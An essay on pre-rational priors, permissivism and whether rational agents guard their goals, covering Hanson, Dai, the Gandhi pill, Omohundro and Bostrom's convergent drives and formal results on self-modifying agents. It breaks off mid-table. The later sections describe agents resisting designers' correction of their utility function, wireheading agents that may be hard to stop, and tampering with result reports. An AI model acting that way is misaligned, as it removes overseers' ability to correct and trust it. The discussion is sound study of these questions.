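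Hanson's main example is an imaginary gene for optimism. Suppose a brother inherits this gene and his sister inherits one for pessimism. They have the same information about a new business, but he gives it a 0.7 chance of success and she gives it 0.5. If he is pre-rational, his pre-prior must give the business a 0.7 chance given the genes they got, and 0.5 given that they got each other's. He must therefore think the business was more likely to succeed if he inherited optimism. But under Mendel's rules of inheritance, each child had the same chance of getting either gene, and which one they got had nothing to do with the business. If he accepts this, his pre-prior must give the business the same chance in both cases, so his prior must be the same whichever gene he inherited.

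The argument leaves him free to keep the optimism normal for his species. It also allows agents to have different priors if they disagree about how those priors arose, because Hanson doesn't require everyone to share a pre-prior. Two astronomers who attribute their disagreement about the size of the universe to their priors could both be pre-rational, but each would have to believe that his own prior was sensitive to that size in a way the other's was not. Hanson thinks ordinary scientific beliefs about heredity and upbringing rarely support such a claim.

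### A robot whose prior depended on a coin flip

Wei Dai tested the condition on a simpler case, which Demski describes in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. Suppose the robot gets 2/3, and the programmer then tells it truthfully how this happened. It is about to see another coin tossed, which has no connection with the programmer's. The table gives two pre-priors that the robot might have:

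| Robot's prior for heads | Next coin | Pre-prior on which the flips are unrelated | Pre-prior that satisfies Hanson's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Heads | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | Tails | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | Heads | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | Tails | 1/6 | 1/3 |

With the first pre-prior, the robot thinks the next coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads whichever prior the programmer gave it. It therefore thinks it would have been mistaken if it had been given the other prior. To be pre-rational, it would need the second pre-prior, on which the programmer's flip carries information about the next coin, but the robot knows that the flip carries none.

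The robot still breaks no law of probability. The two pre-priors differ only in the bottom two rows, which describe a situation the robot knows it is not in. Once the robot takes account of having received 2/3, both pre-priors give heads a probability of 2/3, so it would accept the same bets on the next coin with either.

For the same reason, the robot can't repair itself by adopting the prior its pre-prior supports. If it thinks the flips are unrelated and assigns heads a probability of 2/3 in both cases, its pre-prior supports the prior it already has. A pre-prior that assigned heads 1/2 in both cases would support a different prior, but the robot's present beliefs give it no reason to adopt that pre-prior.

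Dai complained about this lack of guidance in *Reflections on Prerationality*. Expected utility theory has a similar gap, since it offers no guidance for an agent whose preferences fit no combination of prior and utility function. Dai did not think either gap was fatal, but was troubled that so few people had tried to fill them.

Dai's own tentative proposal draws on updateless decision theory. The robot that received 2/3 and the one that might have received 1/3 are in symmetric positions, so each can infer that if it moved to 1/2, the other would do the same. They can't coordinate in this way on any other number, because only 1/2 is equally far from both priors. Suppose the first robot cares equally about accuracy in both situations and measures it by squared error. By its own prior, keeping 2/3 adds nothing to the expected error, but its counterpart's 1/3 adds 0.111, for an average of 0.056.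 If both moved to 1/2, the average would fall to 0.028. The counterpart would reach the same figures by its own prior.

So the robot can have a reason to change its prior without first concluding that 2/3 is wrong. But if it cares only about accuracy in its actual situation, it should keep 2/3, because changing it raises its expected error by 0.028. Dai also noted that an updateless agent would not need to change its prior. It could choose its acts as part of such an agreement and leave its preferences alone, though Dai was unsure whether that would be enough.

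### Whether the robot has made a mistake

Dai thought pre-rationality was closely connected with having a rational creator. Such a creator would give us pre-rational priors, but evolution is not rational, so we have no reason to expect them from it. Hanson replied that he didn't see the condition as depending much on whether one's creator was rational, and that the point was to take account of the information in how one was created. On Demski's reading, Hanson asks people who learn about the genetics of optimism to adjust towards the species average, after which they can regard any remaining influences as rational.

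Hanson was also largely unpersuaded by the complaint about guidance. He answered that a complete procedure for becoming rational from any starting point is too hard to find all at once, so theorists have to collect constraints one at a time. Demski thought this answer made Dai's question sound broader than it was. Dai had asked about one robot that was already rational by the usual Bayesian standards, and Demski thought it reasonable to ask what could motivate that robot to change. Demski compared Hanson's paper to John Nash's work on equilibrium in games, since Nash could propose an equilibrium without explaining how players would reach it. But if nobody could ever explain how an agent becomes pre-rational, Demski would count that as evidence against the pre-rationality condition.

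Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the coin-flip robot, but has "no idea how it should work". The problem is easier to fix in a robot whose stored beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designer can write those beliefs so that, if the damage is not too great, the robot will restore the original values when it finds evidence of a hit. This robot can recognise the altered belief as an error because it still has an undamaged standard, whereas the coin-flip robot had 2/3 from the beginning and has no earlier standard to go back to.

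Demski also doubts that a condition about pre-priors can constrain an agent that doesn't have one. It would be better to state the requirement within the agent's own prior, by saying what a prior must be like for the agent to correct itself when it learns how it was made. Nobody in the exchange offered such a statement.

Even so, Demski thinks it reasonable for two people to average their beliefs if they discover that their beliefs differ only because of genetic chance. A commenter on the post disagreed. In the commenter's example, everyone rolls a die at birth for each of many propositions and uses a tenth of the number rolled as their prior for it. The average prior is 0.35, but the commenter saw no reason to trust an average of arbitrary numbers more than one's own arbitrary number.

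One reply is that averaging reduces the variation without changing the bias. With these dice, giving everyone 0.35 would lower the expected squared error by 0.029, whichever propositions are true. That is the expected reduction from the standpoint of someone who hasn't yet rolled. Someone who has rolled a six, and judges by her resulting prior of 0.6, expects switching to 0.35 to add 0.0625 to her squared error. She should switch only if she has some reason to judge from the earlier standpoint, and Hanson's condition is meant to supply that reason.

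Another argument for the species average is that our untaught beliefs, if they deserve any trust, probably deserve it because evolution favoured ancestors with fairly accurate beliefs. The average keeps that advantage and removes the random variation between individuals. This argument is persuasive for beliefs about falling objects or other people's moods, but there was little selection pressure for accurate beliefs about the size of the universe.

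### Judging one's mind with one's mind

Yudkowsky takes a different view of how someone should respond to a suspect origin, arguing that a person who asks whether to trust her brain can only examine the question with the brain she has. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* considers minds with a prior on which the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep a prior that has never worked, they cite its past failures, which they take as evidence that it will work next time. Nobody has a neutral starting point from which to persuade them otherwise.

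Yudkowsky thinks an agent should be willing to revise its assumptions. When he considers how natural selection produced his own brain, he finds specific reasons to doubt it, since it evolved for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. He also finds an explanation of why it could work at all, because selection would have eliminated minds that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before. If one of his principles fails his examination, he thinks he should change it and then re-examine everything using the improved version.

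*The Genetic Fallacy* applies this to particular beliefs. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since supported it so strongly that its origin no longer matters. When the evidence is less clear, someone who learns that a source was unreliable should doubt everything she got from it, without assuming that the opposite is true. Demski takes Yudkowsky's general position to be that one shouldn't give up a prior merely because a biased process produced it, since no prior rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps.

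Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that the origin of a belief can be a reason to revise it, but Yudkowsky treats the origin only as evidence, which the agent weighs by its present standards. By those standards, a person in the robot's position can recognise 2/3 as odd, because she knows that coins are roughly symmetrical and has seen many of them tossed. The robot knows only what is specified in the example, so it can examine its prior of 2/3 only by using that same prior, and it will find no fault.

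### Permissivism and the pull of one's own prior

Hanson's argument bears on an older dispute in epistemology about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one response. Permissivism is the view that it sometimes supports more than one. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends this view with Gideon Rosen's example of paleontologists who study the same evidence and reach different conclusions about what killed the dinosaurs. The opposing view, uniqueness, implies that one must see some exact number of black ravens before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield doubts that anyone could discover such a number by reasoning well.

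Schoenfield's argument responds to a religious friend who was troubled that she would have believed something else had she grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield argues that if the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, learning this about her upbringing need not make the friend much less confident. Her choice of belief would be arbitrary if she could say only that either belief was rational, but Schoenfield's permissivist has standards for interpreting evidence that she expects to lead her to the truth. The friend can keep her belief because it follows from standards she trusts, though a critic could say the same of the robot's trust in 2/3.

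*Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity* (Levinstein 2015) shows how much this self-trust can commit someone to. Alice and Bob have the same evidence, and each knows that the other is fully rational. If Alice plans to ignore Bob's opinion whatever it turns out to be, she must think that once she knows her own credence, his adds no information about the truth. Levinstein compares this to a preliminary medical test that a second test makes redundant. Alice has to regard Bob's opinion as the preliminary test, though she has no evidence that her judgment is better than his. Hanson's condition requires every agent to take this attitude to everyone else's prior.

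Levinstein illustrates the oddity with a bet. Suppose Alice gives each of 500 independent propositions a probability of 0.6, and Bob gives each of them 0.4. Alice will be 99.9996 per cent confident that more than half are true, while Bob will give this a probability of about two in a million. Each could stake their life savings on the outcome while admitting that taking the other side would be just as rational.

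A second argument counts against permissivism itself. Suppose someone knows that her credences are not fully rational, and would adopt any function she learned was rational, updated on all her evidence. She learns that one function is rational and adopts it, then learns that another is rational too. Had she learned these facts in the opposite order, she would have adopted the other function first. But the order in which she learns two facts should not affect her final credences, so the two functions must agree once each is updated on the fact that both are rational. People could then have different rational priors only if they didn't know about the alternatives.

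Levinstein thinks the permissivist's best reply is that being drawn to a prior can be evidence of its accuracy. The argument shows only that the priors agree about what follows from both being rational, and it doesn't cover the fact that a particular person found one of them more convincing. Some gamblers are good at picking horses but can't explain how they do it, and some forecasters may likewise be right to prefer 0.8 to 0.7 when no argument favours either.

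He supports this with a story about two children. Max was born with the one fully rational prior. Evolution equipped Eve from birth with unjustified but accurate opinions about how people and objects behave. They pool their evidence and bet their lunch money, and Eve keeps winning. Max should eventually defer to her on these subjects, even though she can't give any reason for her opinions.

The same reasoning counts against a prior with the wrong origin. If Alice discovers that someone programmed her with a rational prior picked at random, Levinstein says, she no longer has any reason to prefer it to the other rational priors. This demand is more plausible than Hanson's because it depends on what Alice learns about herself and doesn't require her to think her prior tracks the truth. But it doesn't determine which prior she should adopt instead. Levinstein offers the proposal as a way out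 for the permissivist and does not fully defend it.

### Reliability as the test of a prior

The strict propriety argument measures a prior by its own expectations. Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* proposes an external measure. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations. Beddor extends this to credences and says a prior is justified only if it is accurate enough on average across such situations. He wants to rule out priors like that of the fictional Ira, who is certain from birth that the moon is made of green cheese. Ira obeys the laws of probability, and no evidence logically consistent with his belief can lower his certainty. But his prior scores badly because the moon is not made of cheese in any situation much like his.

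Beddor proves that the most reliable prior for a finite set of relevantly similar situations spreads its probability evenly over them. Any prior's average accuracy across the set equals its expected accuracy calculated with this even prior. Because the accuracy measure is strictly proper, that expected accuracy is highest for the even prior itself, so the even prior also has the highest average accuracy.

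Suppose the next coin lands heads in half the situations relevantly similar to the robot's. Beddor's accuracy score is one minus the squared error, so credences of 2/3 and 1/3 both score 0.72 on average, while 1/2 scores 0.75. In this sense, the robot would do better to move to 1/2, even though it can't tell this from its own prior.

The score depends on the robot's credence, not on how the robot got it. If the programmer had chosen 1/2 by rolling a die, that prior would have been just as reliable as one based on long experience with coins. On this account, a random origin is a reason to suspect that a prior may be unreliable, but not itself a defect. Beddor also suggests setting the bar for justification at the highest reliability the agent can achieve. A robot that could not move from 2/3 might then count as justified, though Beddor would still call its prior suboptimal.

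His proposal shares an unwelcome consequence with other forms of reliabilism. Two people could have the same prior and the same experiences, but if a demon systematically deceived one of them, only the other's prior might be justified, and neither could tell whether she was the one being deceived.

### Whether the argument extends to values

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Stephen Morris asks why economists readily let people have personal utility functions but were reluctant to let them have personal probabilities. Dai asked Hanson a similar question. If an agent should treat the assignment of its prior as information, it should apparently treat the assignment of its utility function the same way. Under Dai's extended condition, every version of an agent that might have existed must have the values of a single pre-agent that learns which utility function it received.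 Information doesn't change utility functions, so all those versions must share one. Dai thought this was absurd, and that it cast doubt on Hanson's condition unless something restricted the condition to priors.

Hanson agreed that people should consider the information in the preferences they were given, but he did not think they should therefore all have the same ones. Beliefs shouldn't vary when only the believer varies, because they are about the world, whereas values are about the person who has them and can reasonably vary with that person. Dai suspected that there was a distinction between what is about the world and what is about oneself, but that it might not match the distinction between the prior and the utility function.

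The coin-flip robot shows why the division between prior and utility function matters. A robot that gives heads a probability of 2/3, and values a dollar equally however the coin lands, will bet exactly like a robot that gives heads 1/2 but values a dollar twice as much after heads as after tails. Hanson's argument would count against the first robot, because its prior is arbitrary, but not against the second, though their bets can't distinguish them. Hanson answers that calling an event unlikely means something different from saying that its outcomes matter less, so a theorist isn't free to swap one for the other.

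Demski also finds the boundary between beliefs and preferences fuzzy, but thinks averaging values is not reasonable in the way averaging beliefs is. The brother and sister with different genes for optimism can expect to reduce their error about the business by averaging their beliefs. If they had inherited different tastes in food, a compromise would have no error to reduce. This reason for treating beliefs and values differently would no longer hold if some values were correct in the way beliefs can be true.

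## Why agents guard their values, and whether rationality requires it

Whether or not any values are correct, an agent has a practical reason to keep the ones it has. It will act on whatever it values later, and those acts will affect things it cares about now. Writers on AI safety have inferred from this that almost any intelligent agent would guard its goals. Some philosophers accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but deny that giving one up is irrational.

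### The Gandhi pill

The usual illustration is the pill that would turn Gandhi into a murderer. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Gandhi refuses an offer of a million dollars to take the pill, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they will if he takes it.

Suppose Gandhi cares only about how many people die. He expects that the pill would make him kill 500 people, and that giving the million dollars he gets for taking it to charity would save 200. By his present values, taking the pill is 300 lives worse than refusing it. Afterwards, his new utility function would count every killing as a gain, and he would be glad he had taken the pill. That future satisfaction gives him no reason to take it now, because he wants to keep people alive and his being glad later wouldn't help with that.

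The same calculation favors taking the pill if Gandhi is going to spend the rest of his life alone on an island. The pill would then kill nobody, and the money would still save 200 people. A Gandhi who cared only about deaths should take it, even though it would make him want to murder people. A Gandhi who also hated the thought of wanting to kill might still refuse. That would be a second-order preference, meaning a preference about his own preferences. Many people would share it, but the argument for guarding one's values relies only on what Gandhi would do after taking the pill.

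### The same change in small steps

In Alexander's next version, Gandhi is again offered a million dollars, but the pill would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again.

The original Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop, because 95 per cent of his pacifism is the least he can safely live with. But the man who decides about the sixth pill will mind violence slightly less than the original did, and may be comfortable with going down to 90 per cent. If every version of Gandhi is willing to become a little more murderous, he will end up killing everyone in sight.

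To put numbers on this, suppose that every version of Gandhi gives a million dollars a value of 1. He also assigns a cost of n²/10 to losing n percentage points of reluctance, counted from the level he has when he does the calculation. The original Gandhi would then value the possible stopping points as follows:

| Pills taken | Value of the money | Cost of the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
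| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The original Gandhi gets the best total from five pills, and a sixth would reduce it to 2.4. But Gandhi after five pills uses 95 per cent as his baseline, so the sixth pill looks to him just as the first one did, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.1. Each pill up to the hundredth looks worth taking when he comes to it, but the original Gandhi values taking all 100 at −900.

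If Gandhi can foresee all this and has no way to stop himself, his choice is between no pills and a hundred, and he should refuse the first one. Alexander finds this odd, since it means turning down what is practically a free million dollars. His solution is for Gandhi to commit in advance to stopping at five, for example by swearing an oath, or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Alexander calls such a boundary a Schelling fence. It has to be hard to move, because once Gandhi is at 95 per cent he will want to set a new limit at 90.

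The same thing can happen without pills. Alexander describes starting a computer game in the evening and planning to stop at midnight. At midnight he values the next ten minutes of play far more than any ten minutes of sleep, so he decides to play until 12:10. At 12:10 he makes the same calculation, and he is still playing at sunrise. Here the passage of time changes his priorities, and he can deal with it in the same way, by treating midnight as a limit he will not renegotiate.

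The original Gandhi endorses a move to 95 per cent, and the man at 95 per cent endorses a move to 90, but the original Gandhi does not prefer 90 to 95. An agent that wants to protect its values therefore has to ask both whether it approves of the next change and which further changes its altered self would approve of.

### The argument for agents in general

Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its general form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He held that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions are working towards it too. He called this tendency a drive, meaning a disposition rather than a psychological urge, as *Instrumental succession* explains. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π can have this drive without caring about its goals for their own sake, because it can see that it will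 calculate fewer digits if it loses interest.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists goal preservation, which he calls goal-content integrity, among the "convergent" instrumental values, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources. He says these would help an agent succeed across a wide range of aims and situations, which leaves room for exceptions.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives an exception in which an agent best achieves her current goal by changing it. The agent, Sia, can repeatedly press one of two buttons, and all she wants is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one. If she presses the left button now, she will alternate between them, which gives her five left presses in ten rounds. She could keep her current goal only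 by never pressing the left button, and then she would get no left presses.

The loss of a goal counts against an act only if some alternative would serve the goal better. Some versions of the argument overlook this. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, discussing Totschnig's work, describes the reasoning that an agent that aims only to maximise its utility function would never knowingly alter it, because it would then no longer maximise that utility. But Sia's later self will sometimes try to press the wrong button, and Sia still does best by letting that happen.

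An agent with several goals may do better overall by letting one of them weaken. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival, which may help an agent with one goal but not with all of its goals taken together. Gandhi's first small pill slightly weakens his pacifism, but the money helps his wish to save lives more than that, so he gains on balance by taking it. An agent can also gain by changing its values when other people respond to what it wants.

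### Three ways to value a change of goal

Whether an agent guards its goals also depends on how it evaluates a change to them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at each step, an act and the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can get a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1, so its total utility can be at most 1/(1 − γ).

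Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the highest possible total is 10. If the agent goes on trying to win, it will earn an average of 0.5 per step in rewards. If it stops caring which moves it makes, it will earn 0.05. The value of the change, counted from the next step, depends on which of three methods the agent uses:

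| Type of agent | Keep the goal | Switch to the constant function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can never do better than to give itself a constant utility function that assigns every outcome a perfect score. The agent might then care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, and could be hard to stop.

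An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but predicts its own behaviour as if modifying itself would not change its policy. It is therefore indifferent between keeping its goal and losing it, and may change its goal by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits.

A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how its altered self would behave. It predicts that a player with the constant function would stop trying to win, so it keeps its current one.

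Gandhi refuses the pill because he reasons like the realistic agent. An ignorant Gandhi would take the pill for the million dollars and expect to remain peaceful. A hedonistic Gandhi would take it if he expected to get more satisfaction from murder than he now gets from peace.

According to the main theorem, if an agent starts with a policy that is optimal by the realistic method, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function. Because the agent gives every observation some probability, handing over to a policy that would choose badly after any one of them would give it less expected utility than keeping its present policy. An agent that chooses optimally will therefore not make the handover, and the same reasoning applies to its successor at the next step.

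Bill Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true of ignorant agents, which can come to harm. Everitt and colleagues show that all the optimal policies of a realistic agent are safe, however it breaks ties. The realistic agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster, or adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations it will never reach.

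The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its utilities and environment respond only to what it does afterwards, not to the modification itself. The tiling theorems make a similar assumption. The model also leaves out changes that someone else makes to the agent. But it lets the agent turn itself into almost anything, so the result also covers agents with less control over themselves.

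Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility functions, since those are what they maximise. Their comparison with the other two methods is more informative. It shows that an intelligent agent guards its goal only if it foresees the effects of changing that goal and judges them by the goal it has now. The theorem assumes that agents judge this way, so it can't show that judging differently is irrational.

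The theorem also doesn't show that guarding a goal is good for anyone besides the agent. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learned more about what they wanted, it may prefer to stop learning. This problem takes a different form when the agent is uncertain about its own utility function. A realistic chess player could also keep its goal intact and tamper with the program that reports the results, because its utility function takes those reports as input.

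### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if it sometimes settles for something slightly worse. They suppose that its choices can fall short of the best by up to some small amount ε. They then work out how much value it might be losing by step t, compared with an unmodified agent in the same situation. Up to a constant factor, the worst case is whichever of these is smaller:

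ε / γ^(t − 1) or 1/(1 − γ)

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. Harm far in the future counts for little in its present calculations, so a small error today is enough for it to adopt a successor that will do great harm later. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, a thousandth of the highest possible total, the formula gives a possible loss of about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45. By step 67, the possible loss reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved. Agents that give more weight to the future deteriorate more slowly. With γ at 0.99 and an error that is again a thousandth of the highest total, the agent could lose everything by step 689.

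Mistaken knowledge doesn't have this effect. Suppose the agent optimises perfectly, but the utility it assigns to each step may be wrong by up to 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case loss is 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.2, whether the agent has taken one step or a thousand. The worst-case loss from errors in the agent's discount rate or its beliefs about its environment is also fixed. A perfect optimiser guards a slightly mistaken utility function as carefully as a correct one, so the mistake doesn't grow.

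These figures are worst-case limits, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will reach them. Their model allows an error of the maximum size at every step, always in the most harmful direction, and nobody corrects the agent. They acknowledge that a model in which large errors are rarer than small ones might be more realistic. Still, the result weakens the inference from the theorem about perfect agents to real ones, because an almost perfectly rational agent need not preserve its goals almost perfectly over a long enough period.

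Small changes also add up to a disaster when Gandhi takes his series of pills, but each version of Gandhi chooses correctly by the values he has at that point, whereas the imperfect optimiser makes a small mistake by its original values and its successor then makes things worse.

### Desires picked at random

Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals, so we can test it by picking goals at random and seeing how often they give an agent reason to preserve them. Gallow does this by supposing that we know nothing about what Sia wants. We can't infer how much she likes one possible outcome from how much she likes another, and we have no reason to expect her to like any outcome more than the rest.

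If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one of the acts would change her desires. A bias towards keeping her desires appears only when she will have a later choice that depends on them.

In Gallow's example, Sia will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires now, she will certainly choose *a*. Suppose first that she cares only about which prize she gets, and that she is equally likely to prefer either one already. If she prefers *a*, the change makes no difference to her, and if she prefers *b*, she has a reason to keep her desires. So she can't have a reason to change them.

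Sia might also care about whether her desires change. She then has three possible outcomes: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If she keeps her desires, she can choose between the first two, but changing them leads only to the third. Gallow concludes that she is more likely than not to keep them. If her liking for each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite, and she keeps her desires with a probability of two thirds. With ten prizes instead of two, the probability would be ten elevenths.

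The bias arises because it is valuable for an agent to be able to choose later by its present standards. It should therefore appear in many other decisions, and Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Gallow doesn't estimate how often an agent would face decisions of this kind, as opposed to ones like the two buttons. A bias in one simple choice may also matter little in a complicated one, where many other considerations apply.

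Gallow also distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse, that something would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't plan to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an agent may be better off keeping its goals but not think that protecting them is worth much trouble. Gandhi can easily refuse the pill, but if he had to spend ten years in a fortress to avoid being drugged, he might do more for pacifism by staying outside and accepting the risk.

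For the sake of argument, Gallow grants the artificial assumption that an agent's desires are chosen at random. People don't acquire their desires that way, and an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that instrumental reasoning alone supports only a moderate tendency to keep one's desires, and that particular desires and circumstances can easily outweigh this tendency.

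### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

The arguments so far concern what an agent would gain or lose by changing its goals. A stronger claim is that an agent makes a mistake in reasoning if it gives up a goal without some compensating advantage. Southan, Ward and Semler deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue against the claim that we could expect a superintelligent AI to preserve its goals, whatever they were, just because it was rational.

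They distinguish means-rationality, which is a matter of adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is a matter of choosing one's ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality in the same way as means-rationality. Omohundro and Bostrom need their argument to work with means-rationality alone, because it is supposed to apply to agents with any goals at all, including goals that no good reason supports. The objection then goes as follows:

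1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. Until an agent gives up a goal, it can do everything that the goal requires of it.
3. Once the agent has given up the goal, it no longer has that goal, so means-rationality doesn't require it to take the means to it.
4. There is therefore no time at which an agent that gives up a goal must be failing to take the necessary means to a goal it has.

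Suppose a gardener wants to plant fifty trees. She digs the holes on Saturday and means to plant the trees on Sunday. On Saturday night she takes a pill that removes her wish to have the trees, and on Sunday she leaves the saplings in their pots. On this view she has changed her mind in an unusual way but has not been irrational, because her goal required the digging on Saturday and she no longer had that goal on Sunday.

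The obvious reply is that she took the pill on Saturday night, when she still wanted the trees. She knew she would have fifty trees if she didn't take it and none if she did. She needed to keep her goal until Sunday to achieve it, so she did not do everything the goal required before she gave it up. If she had poured weedkiller over the saplings that night, no one would doubt that she had acted against her goal, and the pill had the same effect on the number of trees.

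Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that depriving oneself of means one will need later is normally irrational, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If the gardener destroys the saplings, she will wake up on Sunday still wanting trees but unable to plant them. If she takes the pill, she will no longer want trees by the time she fails to plant them, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

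This exception is hard to defend, because an act can be irrational even if the agent no longer has the goal by the time it is frustrated. Suppose a dying man wants his daughter to finish university and has set aside the money for her fees. If he burns the money, he acts against his own goal, although he will be dead and have no goals by the time she has to leave. His act is irrational because he expects it to frustrate what he wants when he acts. The gardener's choice is related to her wish for trees in the same way. One could answer that giving up a goal is different from dying with it, but the argument was supposed to show why that difference matters.

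The objection is more persuasive for goals that matter to an agent only as long as it has them. A smoker who wants a cigarette this evening can take a medicine that removes the craving, and he need not regard the missed cigarette as a loss, because he wanted to smoke only if he still felt like it. The gardener's goal could be similar if she was simply in the mood for planting. But if she wants there to be trees on the hillside however she feels about them next week, she loses something she now cares about by taking the pill. Gandhi likewise wants other people to live whether or not he continues to care about them.

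The disagreement is therefore largely about what it takes to have a goal. Southan uses "goal" to mean an end that an agent intends to bring about, and people often drop their intentions without being irrational. Someone who intends to visit Rome can satisfy the requirement to take the means to their ends by buying a ticket, but also by deciding not to go. Utility functions of the kind that Everitt and colleagues describe, by contrast, assign values to what happens at later times, including times when the agent may have a different utility function. An agent that chooses by such a function will prefer keeping it to giving it up whenever giving it up would lead to worse results by that function.

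Means-rationality doesn't require every agent to evaluate the future as this one does, which limits how far the argument for goal preservation extends. But this limit doesn't show that an agent with preferences about the future can rationally give up what it prefers. If a gardener wants the trees unconditionally and gets nothing in return for taking the pill, taking it is a mistake by the standard of expected utility.

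But she might get something in return. Suppose she values the fifty trees at 50 and a free Sunday with her children at 60, and knows she can't stay away from the hillside while she still wants the trees. Then she should take the pill. Even for an agent whose goals concern the future, giving up a goal is irrational only if it makes things worse overall, judged by everything the agent values.

The objection does not refute the claim that keeping a goal is usually useful, which Southan and his co-authors accept. That claim is the one that matters for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent that picks whichever act it expects to do most for its present goals will normally keep them, whether or not philosophers would call it irrational to drop them. The objection applies when the argument is used to infer, from the premise that an agent is rational and nothing else, that its goals will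 be stable.

### Agents that care only about the present

Some agents have no reason to guard their goals. Suppose a machine can run in either of two modes. In the first, it makes ten pins every day. In the second, it makes ten pins today, but stops wanting to make pins overnight and never makes another. If it cares only about how many pins it makes today, the two modes are equally good. If the second mode made eleven pins today, the machine would choose it, even though it would then lose its goal.

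An agent doesn't have to look very far ahead for this to change. If the machine cared equally about today and tomorrow, the first mode would be worth twenty pins and the second only ten or eleven. With discounting, and no fixed end to its working life, the machine will give up its goal only if it gets more than this many extra pins today:

10 × γ / (1 − γ)

If each day counts for a tenth as much as the one before, the machine needs just over one extra pin to give up its goal, so two would be enough. If each day counts for half as much, it needs more than ten extra pins, and at nine tenths it needs more than ninety. How strongly the machine guards its goal depends on how much it cares about the later pins. Even a highly intelligent agent would give up its goal for almost nothing if it were indifferent to the future.

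Even an agent that cares about the distant future has no reason to guard parts of its goal that will never affect what it does. If the machine wants to make pins without hurting anyone, and it will never be in a position to hurt anyone, it loses nothing by coming to care only about pins. But if there is any chance that it will be in that position, and it cares enough about not hurting people, it has a reason to keep the whole goal.

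## When having a belief or a value has effects of its own

An agent guards its goals because it would act differently if it had others. But a belief or desire can also matter apart from the choices it leads to. It may give the agent information or change how other people behave, and many people care which desires they have as well as what they get. The argument that an agent's own prior and utility function are best leaves out these effects, and so does Policy Fairness, the assumption that an agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour.

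When having a particular prior or utility function has effects of its own, an agent may gain more, by her present standards, from having a new one than she loses from any different choices it leads her to make.

### Changing a prior in order to learn

Ye introduces the case for beliefs with a choice of lunch. A diner knows that the chicken salad has a utility of 1. She has never tried the duck-egg soup and thinks it equally likely to be worth 5 or −5. If only today's lunch mattered, she should order the salad, because the soup has an expected utility of 0. But she will choose between the same two dishes again next week. If she orders the salad today, she will order it again, for a total of 2. If she orders the soup and loves it, she will have it again, for a total of 10. If she hates it, she will switch to the salad, for a total of −4. Ordering the soup today therefore gives an average total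 of 3, so she should order it.

Now suppose that someone gives each of two possible worlds a probability of 1/2. God offers to tell her tomorrow which one is actual, provided that she changes her prior today to 1/3 for the first world and 2/3 for the second. Ye measures accuracy by adding up her squared errors about both worlds and putting a minus sign in front. By her present prior, she expects these scores:

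| | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
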